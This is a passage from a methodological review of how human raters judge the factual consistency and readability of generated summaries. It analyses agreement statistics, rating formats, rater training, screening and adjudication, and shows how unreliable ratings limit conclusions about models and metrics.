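| 4 | The summary says the barrier "will" protect the building, where the article says "may" |
| 3 | The summary adds that the town paid the other half of the bill |
| 2 | The weekday, the number of months and the librarian's first name are all wrong |
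| 1 | The summary adds that the flood killed two people |

These examples show raters that inventing two deaths is worse than making three small errors, which they couldn't tell from a definition of consistency alone. The examples don't show how to score a summary with both an exaggeration and an unsupported payment. Raters also need borderline examples. After a pilot study, Alansari and Luqman added borderline counterexamples to their Arabic guidelines, including cases that look like hallucinations but don't count as them.

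### Whether better wording raises agreement

Researchers usually test new guidelines by measuring agreement again. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that the same experts do another round of annotation after each revision. This shows whether agreement has reached an acceptable level, but not whether the revision caused it, because the experts have also had more practice and have discussed their disagreements.

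*Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) provides slightly better evidence. Two of its co-authors labelled three batches of 114, 114 and 228 examples, and agreement rose on every measure. It rose most on which words to highlight, after a major rewrite of that part of the guidelines. Practice alone would not obviously explain why highlighting improved most, but discussion might, because the two raters talked about their work between batches, presumably focusing on whatever had gone worst.

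Other revisions made little difference. For *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), raters marked the outcomes reported in abstracts of clinical trials. Average kappa was 0.748 with the first version of the guidelines and 0.738 with the second. The raters used each version on a different collection of abstracts, so harder texts in the second collection could have hidden an improvement.

In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) had five clinical experts check health claims from Reddit against abstracts of clinical trials. The experts refined the guidelines over three rounds and met for four hours in total. In the last round, which covered five claims, their agreement on whether the evidence supported the claim had a kappa of only 0.12.

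The kappa of 0.12 makes the experts look more divided than they were. They answered "No Relevant Abstracts" in 20 of 25 verdicts, so two experts would agree by chance about two thirds of the time, and a kappa of 0.12 means they agreed about 70% of the time. Their ratings of the 50 abstracts are more informative. Kappa was 0.71 for whether an abstract studied the relevant treatment but 0.20 for whether it studied the relevant outcome. One patient had written that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Some experts took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others took it to mean skipping periods, a disagreement that no definition of "supports" can settle.

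*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) argues that its refined guidelines left only genuine boundary cases, because all five raters chose different labels for only about 1% of the samples. This is weak evidence, since five raters choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

None of these 2025 and 2026 studies isolates the effect of the guidelines' wording. A controlled test would randomly assign new raters to the old or the new guidelines, have both groups score the same summaries, and compare the agreement within each group. Without such a test, we can't tell whether a rise in agreement after a revision comes from the wording, practice, discussion or easier texts.

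### One clause at a time

Smaller units should help because raters no longer have to combine their verdicts into one score and are less likely to skip a claim.

The best-known test is by Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*. They used 120 summaries of two kinds. One kind described science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset, and the other described biomedical papers from PubMed. People had written some of the summaries, and models that predate ChatGPT, such as BART and LongT5, had generated the rest. Three raters answered yes or no for each clause, and a summary's score was the percentage of supported clauses. Other raters scored the same summaries as a whole. Krishna and colleagues then calculated the standard deviation of the three scores for each summary, on a 100-point scale:

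| Summaries | Whole-summary scores | Clause-by-clause scores |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with the models blocked from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The spread fell in all three sets, but much less for the PubMed summaries in which the models could not copy from the source. Copied clauses are easy to verify, which may explain the difference.

Averaging many verdicts also lowers the spread, even if the individual verdicts are no more consistent. On SQuALITY, all three raters agreed on 82% of the clauses, so any two disagreed on 12% on average. If each verdict counted as a score of 0 or 100, the standard deviation for a single clause would be about 24 points, more than the 18.5 for whole summaries. The summaries averaged 227 words, or perhaps 20 clauses. Averaging 20 independent verdicts would divide the standard deviation by the square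 root of 20, reducing it to about 5.5. Averaging alone could therefore explain most of the improvement.

Another of their results supports this explanation. When each rater judged only half of the clauses, the spread rose by 30% to 40%, compared with the 41% expected from halving the number of independent verdicts. On PubMed, when raters judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, the whole-summary scores had the smaller spread.

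The improvement is still useful, just as a test with 20 questions measures a student better than a test with one. Averaging cancels out random slips, though not a rater's general strictness. However, a smaller spread between raters helps little if the scores of different summaries also move closer together. Krishna and colleagues did not publish a reliability coefficient for the whole-summary scores, but they did correlate both kinds of score with automatic metrics. On PubMed, the confidence intervals for these correlations were on average 0.15 wide with clause scores and 0.35 with whole-summary scores. Compressing a scale does not change its correlations, so clause scores probably did separate the summaries more reliably.

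The whole-summary and clause ratings differed in more than the size of the unit. The whole-summary scores for SQuALITY came from an earlier study, with different raters and a scale from 1 to 100. For PubMed, Krishna and colleagues recruited new raters for the whole summaries, so that earlier clause judgements would not influence them. These raters used a scale from 0 to 5, with only the two ends described. Their instructions accepted anything "heavily implied" by the source, a phrase that was not in the clause instructions. Any of these changes could partly explain the difference in spread.

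The clause method made the estimates more precise, but both methods ranked the systems in the same order. On SQuALITY, for example, human-written summaries came first, followed by those from the stronger version of BART.

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether highlighting possible evidence in the source would help raters. They planted errors in 50 clauses and compared raters who saw no highlights, automatic highlights or highlights chosen by the researchers. Accuracy was 92% or 93% in every condition. Fleiss's kappa was 0.71 without highlights and 0.63 to 0.64 with them. Most of the raters they questioned said they still had to read the whole document.

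### A randomised comparison of sentences and whole answers

In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of different raters by having each physician rate the same answers both as a whole and one sentence at a time, on separate occasions and in a partly randomised order. Six physicians took part, and three rated each answer. Other physicians, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B had written the answers, which responded to 100 questions from real patients.

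Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters can check a fact in isolation but need the whole answer to judge relevance. This is plausible, but the result is hard to interpret because they used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters answering at random would use every option equally often. It is therefore high whenever nearly all answers receive the same verdict.

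Average correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.78 to 0.93 for the three sources of answers when physicians rated whole answers, and 0.93 to 0.99 when they rated sentences. The table below treats these averages as the share of favourable verdicts, and shows what Randolph's kappa would be if physicians gave such verdicts at those rates but otherwise at random:

| Quality and unit | Published agreement | Agreement from random verdicts |
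|---|---|---|
| Correctness, whole answers | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Correctness, sentences | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| Relevance, whole answers | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Relevance, sentences | 0.29 to 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.41 |

The ranges for sentences cover two ways of counting the verdicts. The calculation is approximate because some verdicts were neutral. Even so, the rise for correctness and the fall for relevance are about as large as expected from the change in how often physicians gave a favourable verdict. The study was well designed, but these figures do not show that smaller units made the physicians' judgements more alike.

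Unlike in *LONGEVAL*, changing the unit altered the study's conclusions. Physicians' answers scored lowest for correctness when raters judged whole answers (0.78) and highest when they judged sentences (0.99). Bologna and colleagues think the raters favoured the models' longer, more elaborate answers, and that judging single sentences removed this bias. Alternatively, some short answers may have left out something important, which raters judging one sentence at a time would be less likely to penalize.

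Rating by sentence also took almost twice as long as rating the whole answer, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Judging three sentences instead of six took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from all six.

### Choosing the best and worst summary

Raters can also compare summaries with one another. In best-worst scaling, a rater reads several summaries of the same article and picks the most and least consistent. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with five-point and ten-point scales. Four models, including BART and PEGASUS, summarized 100 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and three crowdsourced raters judged each summary.

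The study measured reliability in two ways. Krippendorff's alpha shows how well raters agreed about individual summaries. For split-half reliability, the researchers divided the ratings into two groups and calculated the correlation between the groups' results for the four models. The published table multiplies both by 100, and the values here are on the usual scale:

| Answer format | Alpha, CNN/DailyMail | Split-half, CNN/DailyMail | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, XSum |
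|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point scale | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, plus the size of the gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The best format depended on how much the summaries differed. On CNN/DailyMail, the four models' averages on the five-point scale were all between 3.86 and 4.02, with many 4s and 5s, and best-worst scaling was much more reliable than the five-point scale. On XSum, one model averaged 2.79 and the others 3.29 to 3.43, and the five-point scale worked about as well as best-worst scaling.

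Best-worst scaling helps with similar summaries because every rater must choose one best and one worst from each set of four. All raters therefore have the same score distribution, which rules out a restricted range and differences in strictness. On a rating scale, a rater who sees little difference can give all four summaries a 5.

The split-half figures are less precise than they look because each is a correlation across only four models. One weak model, as on XSum, can make the correlation very high, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.93 there means little. Alpha was at most 0.31 in any format, so raters often disagreed about individual summaries even when they ranked the models consistently.

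Tang, Fabbri and colleagues also report that fewer summaries received conflicting judgements under best-worst scaling. On CNN/DailyMail, raters differed on 75% of summaries, compared with 88% on the five-point scale and 96% on the ten-point scale. But under best-worst scaling a summary can only be marked best, worst or neither. Three raters choosing at random would differ on 84% of summaries that way, and on 96% if they used each point of a five-point scale equally often. Much of the advantage therefore comes from having fewer possible answers. The ten-point scale had the most conflicting scores but a higher alpha than the five-point scale on both datasets, which suggests that many of the extra conflicts were small.

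Comparisons also lose information, because annotators must pick a best and a worst summary even when all four are faithful or all four invent something. Best-worst scaling can therefore show which model is more consistent, but not whether any model is consistent enough to use. Asking annotators how large the gap is between best and worst does not solve this, because the gap is just as small when all four summaries are equally bad as when they are equally good.

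### Leaving out the ties

Raters who compare two summaries may also be allowed to call them equal. In *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare summaries by versions of BART and either prefer one or call both "equally factual" or "equally non-factual". Three raters judged a shared set of 50 pairs, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.309. It was 0.615 on the pairs where all three had chosen a winner.

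Cao and colleagues attribute the lower value to the "equal" options. When both summaries contained errors, some raters followed the instructions and chose the one with fewer, while others marked both as equally non-factual. A stricter rule for ties might well have helped, but the rise to 0.615 is not evidence of this, because the filter selects the easier pairs. It keeps a pair only if none of the three raters judged the summaries equal, which removes every disagreement between a rater who preferred one summary and a rater who saw a tie.

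Cao and colleagues do not say how many pairs remained, but their figures fit 19 of the 50, with all three raters agreeing on 14. Without the "equal" options, raters would also have had to choose a winner for the other 31 pairs. If they had chosen at random, kappa for all 50 pairs would have been about 0.24. The true value could be higher, since a rater who sees a tie may still have a slight preference, but 0.615 is not a reasonable estimate of it.

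The same problem arises when researchers drop "unsure" answers or ambiguous sentences before calculating agreement. The result describes only the remaining items, and readers need to know how many there are. Researchers who want to test a new answer format have to use it to collect new ratings of every item.

### Errors that a strict rule misses

Telling raters to ignore the errors that are hardest to judge can raise agreement. If the guidelines for the library summary exclude omissions, A and B will no longer disagree about the missing opening hours, but a reader may still turn up on a day when the library is closed.

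In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) studied short-story summaries written by models up to GPT-4 and Claude 3. They told raters to ignore commentary, meaning sentences that interpret the story's themes instead of describing its plot. The rule is sensible because readers often interpret stories differently, but a summary could get the point of a story completely wrong in its commentary and still count as consistent.

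Three raters labelled each sentence of these summaries, and their Fleiss's kappa was 0.85, higher than in most studies of consistency. The study counted a summary as unfaithful if at least two raters marked the same sentence. Of the 96 summaries, 61 passed. Three of the researchers then labelled whole summaries without seeing the other labels, and discussed each case until they agreed. Their published accuracy figures imply that they judged 19 of the 61 unfaithful. They also missed 11 of the 35 summaries that the sentence-level raters had found unfaithful.

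The researchers' own kappa before discussion was only 0.27. Subbiah and colleagues reviewed and merged the labels from several methods, because each had found real errors that the others had missed. If they had chosen a method by agreement alone, they would have kept the sentence labels and missed the errors that only the researchers noticed.

Clause-by-clause scores have a different weakness because they count every clause equally, as Krishna and colleagues acknowledge. As with hallucination density, the library summary with two invented deaths would score higher than the one with three small errors, even if raters agreed perfectly on every clause.

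Researchers can avoid some of this loss by asking separate questions. Raters can mark each clause as supported or unsupported under a strict rule, then rate how serious each error is and say whether the summary leaves out anything a reader needs. Agreement on the last two questions will probably be lower. In *CQA-Eval*, physicians agreed poorly on whether an answer communicated risks, with values from 0.24 to 0.43 across the units they used. Bologna and colleagues suggest that this is hard to judge because raters have to think about what the answer should have contained. Low agreement is not a good reason to drop the question, because patients can be harmed when an answer omits a dangerous side effect.

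## Training, selecting and reconciling raters

Researchers can raise agreement by training raters, screening out raters who score differently from the rest, or adjudicating disagreements through discussion or a further judgement. Adjudication changes scores that already exist. Many studies combine these steps and report a single agreement figure, so readers can't tell what each step contributed.

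### Practice on summaries with known scores

Raters of generated text usually train on items that already have reference scores. For *SEAHORSE*, researchers prepared 109 summaries with reference scores, and each trainee rated 20 to 30 of them. Trainees who did well started work. The others received feedback and rated another 10 to 20, repeating this as often as necessary. The researchers later removed a few approved raters whose work had problems and discarded their ratings.

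This procedure both trains and screens raters. A trainee who passes may have improved or may have been lucky. Suppose the test has 20 questions and the pass mark is 18. A rater who is right 80% of the time passes about one test in five, and has an even chance of passing at least once in three attempts without improving. *SEAHORSE* gives neither the pass mark nor the agreement before training. Its alphas of 0.47 for attribution and 0.35 for grammar come from raters who had been both trained and selected, so they do not measure the effect of training alone.

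Chen and colleagues also measured rater accuracy for TRIVIA+, the 2026 benchmark of answers written from reference material. They trained 18 people over two rounds, checking their labels and giving detailed feedback on systematic errors. Afterwards, individual raters were right about 77% of the time, and when two raters agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

If two raters are each right 77% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should be right about 92% of the time when they agree on a yes-or-no question. With four labels, as here, the figure should be even higher. The measured figure was 89%, so the raters probably made some of the same mistakes. In the first round of the main work, two matching labels settled a case, so any mistake both raters made stayed in the data.

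Chen and colleagues then removed several raters and collected three labels for each remaining item. Voting raises accuracy even if no individual rater improves. On a yes-or-no question, three raters with unrelated errors and 77% accuracy produce a correct majority about 87% of the time. Without a measurement from before the training, nobody can tell how much training, screening and voting each contributed to the final quality.

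*Guidelines for Fine-grained Sentence-level Arabic Readability Annotation* (Habash, Taha-Thomure and colleagues, 2025) tracked agreement as raters gained practice. Five educators graded the readability of Arabic sentences on 19 levels, from kindergarten to postgraduate. The sentences came from existing documents, not from language models. After three pilot rounds, the raters scored each new batch independently and then met to settle their differences.

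| Stage | Batches | Exact agreement | Average distance in levels | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third pilot | 1 | 37.5% | 1.69 | 0.79 |
| Phase 1 | 2 | 48.4% | 1.38 | 0.80 |
| Phase 2, first part | 6 | 49.4% | 1.21 | 0.72 |
| Phase 2, second part | 10 | 67.6% | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Exact agreement rose by 30 percentage points, but quadratic kappa was the same at the end as at the start. The raters disagreed about half as often by the end, but the typical disagreement only narrowed from 2.7 levels to 2.5. Fewer disagreements should still have raised kappa, so the later batches probably covered a narrower range of levels or contained a few very wide disagreements. The range seems to matter, because Habash and colleagues got a kappa of 0.82 for phase 2 when they pooled all the sentences and 0.76 when they averaged the batches.

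The guidelines in this study contain many explicit rules, such as one that puts a sentence with a five-syllable word at level 6 or higher. Raters can learn such rules with practice, but they have less to learn when they score a general impression of how easily a summary reads.

### What controlled studies of training found

Personnel psychologists have studied rater training much more thoroughly, mostly with people who score job performance. Their preferred method is frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared standard for each quality. A trainer explains the scale with examples of good and poor performance, and the trainees score a practice case. The trainer then gives them the reference scores and the reasons for them. A session can take as little as 45 minutes.

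This training improves accuracy, according to *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than four times as many studies as its 1994 predecessor. The size of the improvement depended on how accuracy was measured, and was among the largest for how well a rater's scores reproduce the true differences between people on one quality. That is encouraging for text evaluation, where raters also have to tell items apart. The benefit may also last. *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (2016) tested people immediately and again after two weeks without practice, and found that trained raters scored more like experts than a control group did.

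In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) examined the effects of practice, feedback and instruction separately. Practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. Instruction in how to rate accurately raised agreement between raters but did not make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. Researchers who measured only kappa would have seen the higher agreement and missed the lack of improvement in accuracy.

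Some small randomised studies of rater training found no clear benefit. *Rater Training in Medical Education*, a review, describes one in which eight surgeons scored a video of knot-tying. Reliability was 0.80 without training and 0.71 with it, but the training only warned surgeons about common rating errors and did not teach a shared standard. In another study, 44 surgeons received either a short or a long version of frame-of-reference training. Accuracy was 80% with the short version and 88% with the long one, a difference that was not statistically significant. That study could not show whether training works, because every surgeon received some.

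*Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool* (da Costa, Beckett and colleagues, 2017) is the controlled study of rater training whose task most resembles checking factual consistency. Raters read reports of clinical trials and judged, for example, whether patients could have known which treatment they were receiving. As in a consistency check, they had to find the relevant passage and decide what it supported.

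The researchers randomly assigned four doctoral students to two kinds of training. All four heard the same one-hour lecture. Two of them also received detailed written rules and practised on ten reports, with a discussion of their answers after the fifth and the tenth. This took about eight hours in total. Both pairs then independently assessed 56 new reports. The table gives the range of weighted kappa across the types of bias:

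| Training | Agreement within the pair | Agreement with experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture only | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.10 to 0.81 |
| Rules and practice | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

Training brought the students into much closer agreement with each other than with the experienced raters. For example, the trained pair agreed perfectly with each other on whether the people who measured the results knew which treatment each patient had received, but their kappa with the experienced raters on this question was only 0.41.

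da Costa and colleagues call this a pilot study, and two raters per group is very few. A different pair of students might have agreed well without the practice. One of the experienced raters also trained the students, so agreement with the experts partly reflects how well the students had learned that person's habits. And since only the trained pair received the written rules, the study can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of better instructions.

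Practice with feedback is the part of frame-of-reference training most likely to carry over to factual consistency, because many of the answers can be checked against the source. The training mainly teaches raters what each score means, so it should reduce differences in how they define the scores and how strictly they apply them, but it may do little for raters who overlook an invented date.

Training in observation, which teaches raters to watch closely and take notes on what they see, may work better for reducing missed errors. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* cites the 1994 meta-analysis, in which this training raised rating accuracy by 0.77 standard deviations and observation accuracy by 0.49, but few studies had tested the training. Raters of summaries could similarly write down the source passage for each claim.

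In language testing, trainee raters for a large essay test may have to match the reference score on at least 25 of 50 practice essays and miss by more than one point on no more than two. If the scores are spread evenly over a six-point scale, a trainee who only just passes can have a quadratic-weighted kappa of about 0.89 with the reference scores while mis-scoring half the essays. A test for raters of factual consistency should also require them to find particular errors, because one point may be the difference between no error and one error.

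Tests with planted errors can also provide immediate feedback. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, notes that working raters rarely receive such feedback because it takes so much effort to produce. Feedback on a planted error takes little effort, because whoever changed the repair bill from £600,000 to £800,000 already knows what the rater should have found.

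### Screening out raters

Screening can raise agreement among crowdsourced raters. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) screened 200 experienced Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who studied definitions and examples of six qualities, including faithfulness and grammar, and then rated three summaries. The last summary included an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select specific answers, which 62 workers failed to follow. Only 26 workers made no more than one mistake, and 12 of those completed a further hour of rating. The procedure cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 who passed.

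Zhang and colleagues then asked the 12 to judge how much information pairs of summaries shared, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight finished, and their alpha was 0.534. For 276 workers who had not gone through the screening, it was 0.080. The researchers also tried filtering this second group afterwards with a statistical model called MACE, which estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers:

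| Raters | Share kept | Tasks covered | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100% | 30 of 30 | 0.080 |
| Filtered afterwards, lenient threshold | 19.2% | 30 of 30 | 0.380 |
| Filtered afterwards, medium threshold | 15.9% | 27 of 30 | 0.472 |
| Filtered afterwards, strict threshold | 7.6% | 18 of 30 | 0.754 |
| Screened in advance | 4% | 30 of 30 | 0.534 |

The strict filter produced the highest alpha, but it left 12 of the 30 tasks with no ratings and the rest with an average of 1.2 raters. Screening raters in advance avoids that problem, and it is easier to defend because the raters are selected using different summaries from the ones used to measure agreement.

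Higher agreement did not demonstrably improve accuracy. On 50 randomly chosen questions, the correlation between the screened workers' scores and those of experts was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is compatible with either good or terrible accuracy, and its width is typical of about ten data points, not 50. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' scores, so the experts' scores were not hopelessly noisy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their procedure needs a separate check of correctness.

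Selecting raters because they agree can produce high agreement by chance alone. Suppose 20 raters each toss a coin to decide whether each of ten summaries is consistent. Of the 190 possible pairs, on average about two will agree on at least nine summaries. If a researcher hired one of these pairs and reported its kappa on those summaries, the agreement would be due to chance. Wallace and colleagues chose their freelancer in much this way, which may partly explain why agreement later fell in their study of clinical trial summaries.

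Filtering can also change which items remain. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one rater had given a main label to only 184 of 1,677 texts. When the researchers filtered the texts according to that rater's behaviour, agreement between two other raters rose from 0.38 to 0.49 on a measure of overlapping labels. Those two raters' answers had not changed, so they must have already agreed more on the texts that remained. The higher figure is therefore not a corrected version of the lower one, as the paper warns.

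Raters may also disagree for good reasons, but an agreement filter removes them regardless. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found three datasets whose creators had excluded raters for being inconsistent with other raters. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) examined which raters such a filter removes. In one dataset on toxic language, it removed 12 raters who leaned Republican, three who leaned Democratic and two who leaned independent. In another, it removed eight or nine from each group. Filtering therefore doesn't always favour one side, but researchers can't tell whether it has without checking which raters it removed.

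The students in the trial by da Costa and colleagues reached near-perfect agreement with no one removed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, is therefore too strong in arguing that high agreement requires researchers to eliminate divergent raters or labels. Its argument does apply when researchers decide which raters to keep by how well they agree.

A rater who disagrees with the others about factual consistency may be the most careful one. Suppose 20 summaries each contain an error, and half of the errors are subtle. Three raters catch only the ten obvious errors, while a fourth catches all 20. The fourth agrees least with the group, so filtering raters by agreement would remove this person, raising kappa to 1 but losing half the errors. The Dawid–Skene model, which Chen and colleagues used to find low performers, carries a similar risk because it estimates each rater's error rate from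 the raters' labels, without an answer key. Tests with known answers are safer, as are checks of behaviour, such as whether a rater spent long enough on the task to have read the article.

### Reconsidering disagreements

In *SummEval*, the three experts' alpha rose from 0.413 to 0.713 after a second round in which they rechecked only their larger disagreements. Fabbri and colleagues asked an expert to recheck a score if it was more than two points from another expert's and the other two were within a point of each other. If two scores were that far apart but none was a clear outlier, all three experts rechecked theirs. They could see one another's original scores.

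An expert who had given a 1 therefore knew when the other two had given a 5. If the expert then changed the score, they might have found a real mistake or deferred to the majority. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that scores could drift towards the average, and say that they encouraged the experts to remain critical. How often either happened can't be determined from the final scores.

Reconciling large disagreements can raise quadratic kappa substantially even when raters share no judgement, because the statistic squares the differences between scores. Suppose raters A and B score summaries from 1 to 5 at random, using each score equally often. Their quadratic kappa is 0. If B then adopts A's score wherever the two differ by more than two points, only 24% of B's scores change, but kappa rises to 0.68.

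The expert agreement of 0.713 in *SummEval* was measured after the experts had seen each other's work. Many of their changes were probably corrections, but 0.413 is the better estimate of how well another expert would reproduce the scores independently.

Averaging the three experts' independent first-round scores would have produced fairly reliable results without a second round. If a single rater's reliability is r, the average of three raters has reliability 3r/(1 + 2r), which is 0.68 for the first-round value of 0.413. Averaging would not, however, have removed errors that a second look could correct.

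Discussion is also unlikely to find errors that everybody missed. After each batch of Arabic sentences, Habash and colleagues had the raters agree on a final level. This matched at least one rater's original level 86.8% of the time and lay within the range of the original levels 99.2% of the time, so the raters almost always chose an existing opinion or compromised. In *SummEval*, the experts had no reason to revisit a summary on which they had all made the same mistake.

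Adjudication is still useful for producing final labels, provided researchers keep the original ones. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit of published papers, at least two people independently extracted the details of each paper, then discussed their differences, and a third person settled any that remained. The audit reports an alpha of 0.585 for agreement between people and uses the settled labels as an answer key for testing models. Habash and colleagues likewise measured agreement on each batch before the group discussed it. Because the next batch was new, any improvement on it reflected what the raters had learned rather than copying of each other's labels.

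### Effects on consistency and on readability

Very few of these studies let us compare factual consistency with readability. In the biomedical study by Yuan and colleagues, a third person's revisions raised kappa from 0.75 to 0.87 for consistency and from 0.68 to 0.82 for fluency, which removed a little under half of the disagreement on each. But the same person revised both sets of scores, so the increase doesn't show that two people would agree better. *SummEval* reports a single alpha for all four qualities, so it can't show whether the second round helped one more than another. The later review of labels in TofuEval covered consistency errors but not readability.

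None of the training studies reports agreement on both factual consistency and readability before and after training. Training could well help more with consistency, because a trainer can point to the passage that contradicts a claim, whereas the reference score for readability is somebody's impression. Raters who learn to reproduce that score will agree better with each other, but they may judge less like the people who will read the summaries.

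### How to isolate the effect of training

A convincing experiment would take raters who had not been selected for agreement and randomly assign them to a training group or a control group. Both groups would receive the same written rules and spend the same amount of time on the task. The training group would practise on scored summaries with feedback, while the control group would read and score the same summaries without feedback. Everyone would then rate new summaries for consistency and readability without seeing anyone else's scores. The analysis would include all the raters who started, even those who did badly in training.

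Some of the new summaries should contain planted errors, because training can raise kappa by teaching raters to miss the same errors. Suppose 50 of 100 summaries contain an error, and raters never flag an accurate summary. Two raters who each catch 80% of the errors independently have a kappa of 0.67. If training teaches another pair to check only names and numbers, and both catch the same 25 errors, their kappa is 1, even though they miss half the errors. The test also needs accurate summaries with unusual but supported details, so that raters can't succeed by marking everything down.

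The experiment needs many more than two raters per group. With 20 planted errors, chance alone would make a rater's detection rate vary by about 10 percentage points, and differences between people might raise that to 12. With two raters in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be 12 points, which is too large to detect a rise from 70% to 80%. Having 20 raters in each group would reduce it to just under 4 points, which is small enough.

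## What low agreement does to the conclusions of an evaluation

Ratings with a quadratic kappa of 0.4 can be enough to show which of two models writes more consistent summaries, but they are too unreliable to decide whether one particular summary is safe to publish. When there are many items, a kappa of 0.4 means that only about 40% of the variance in one rater's scores reflects real differences between summaries.

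### Single summaries and whole systems

If one rater's consistency scores have a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale and a reliability of 0.4, the error variance is 0.6, so the errors have a standard deviation of 0.77 points. About 95% of the scores fall within 1.5 points of each summary's true quality, and a summary that deserves a 3 could easily receive a 2 or a 4.

Much of the rating error averages out when researchers compare two models' mean scores. The variance of the scores is 2.5 times the variance of true quality (1/0.4), so if each model summarizes its own random sample of articles, the comparison needs 2.5 times as many summaries as it would with error-free scores, such as 250 per model instead of 100.

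In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), raters marked errors in texts generated from data. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90 for whole systems but 0.37 for individual tokens (words or parts of words). The paper treats the higher value as confirmation that its ranking of the models is valid, but raters can make the same mistakes, so the value is better evidence that similar raters would produce the same ranking.

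Rating more items also does not remove a rater's lasting preference for one model's style, because that preference biases the scores in the same direction on every summary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured this effect with model judges. However many questions a single judge scored, reliability levelled off at 0.60 on one question set and 0.79 on another. On three of the four sets, two judges with 30 questions did better than one judge with unlimited questions. Human raters have habits too, and in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the ideal number of raters for one dataset rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items.

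Models of similar quality are the hardest to compare. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), human agreement rose when the comparison included only the most distinct systems, but did not improve when it included only the best ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that most comparisons in large preference datasets involve small differences, which need far more judgements than researchers usually collect. An inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

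For ranking systems, a repeat study is more informative than kappa. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compares pairs of studies that use the same method and counts how often every significant difference between systems in the first study has the same direction in the second.

### Averaging several raters

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 that predicts how much averaging helps. If one rater's reliability is r, the mean of k raters has

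reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.4, the mean of three raters' scores has a reliability of 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. Reaching 0.8 takes six raters (2.4/3.0).

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on 353 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity of meaning. In the original data, reliability was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the mean of 13. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair, and alpha between the sets was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for the means. From only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted the whole curve of reliability against number of raters. They recommend publishing both figures, because the single-rater figure describes the rating process and the figure for the mean describes the data that other researchers will use.

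The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, which is not true if they all miss the same invented date. Suppose that 30% of the variance in one rater's scores reflects the texts' actual factual consistency, 10% comes from errors that every rater makes, and 60% comes from individual errors. Kappa would be 0.4, because shared errors count as agreement. The formula would then give the mean of six raters a reliability of 0.80, but only 60% of the variance in that mean would reflect factual consistency. Adding more raters could not raise that share above 75%.

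The same caution applies to panels of model judges. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) uses the formula for five judges from different companies and describes the result as an upper-bound estimate because the judges are not interchangeable.

### The highest correlation a metric can reach

Researchers often test an automatic metric by correlating its scores with human ones. Even a perfect metric cannot reach 1, because the human scores contain errors that it does not share. If T is the variance in true quality and E is the variance of the errors, the highest possible correlation is

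T / √(T × (T + E)) = √(T / (T + E))

This is the square root of the human scores' reliability. For one rater with a reliability of 0.4, it is √0.4, or about 0.63. The last column of the table shows how well another human rater of the same quality would do against the same scores:

| Raters averaged | Reliability of the mean | Correlation for a perfect metric | Correlation for another human rater |
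|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

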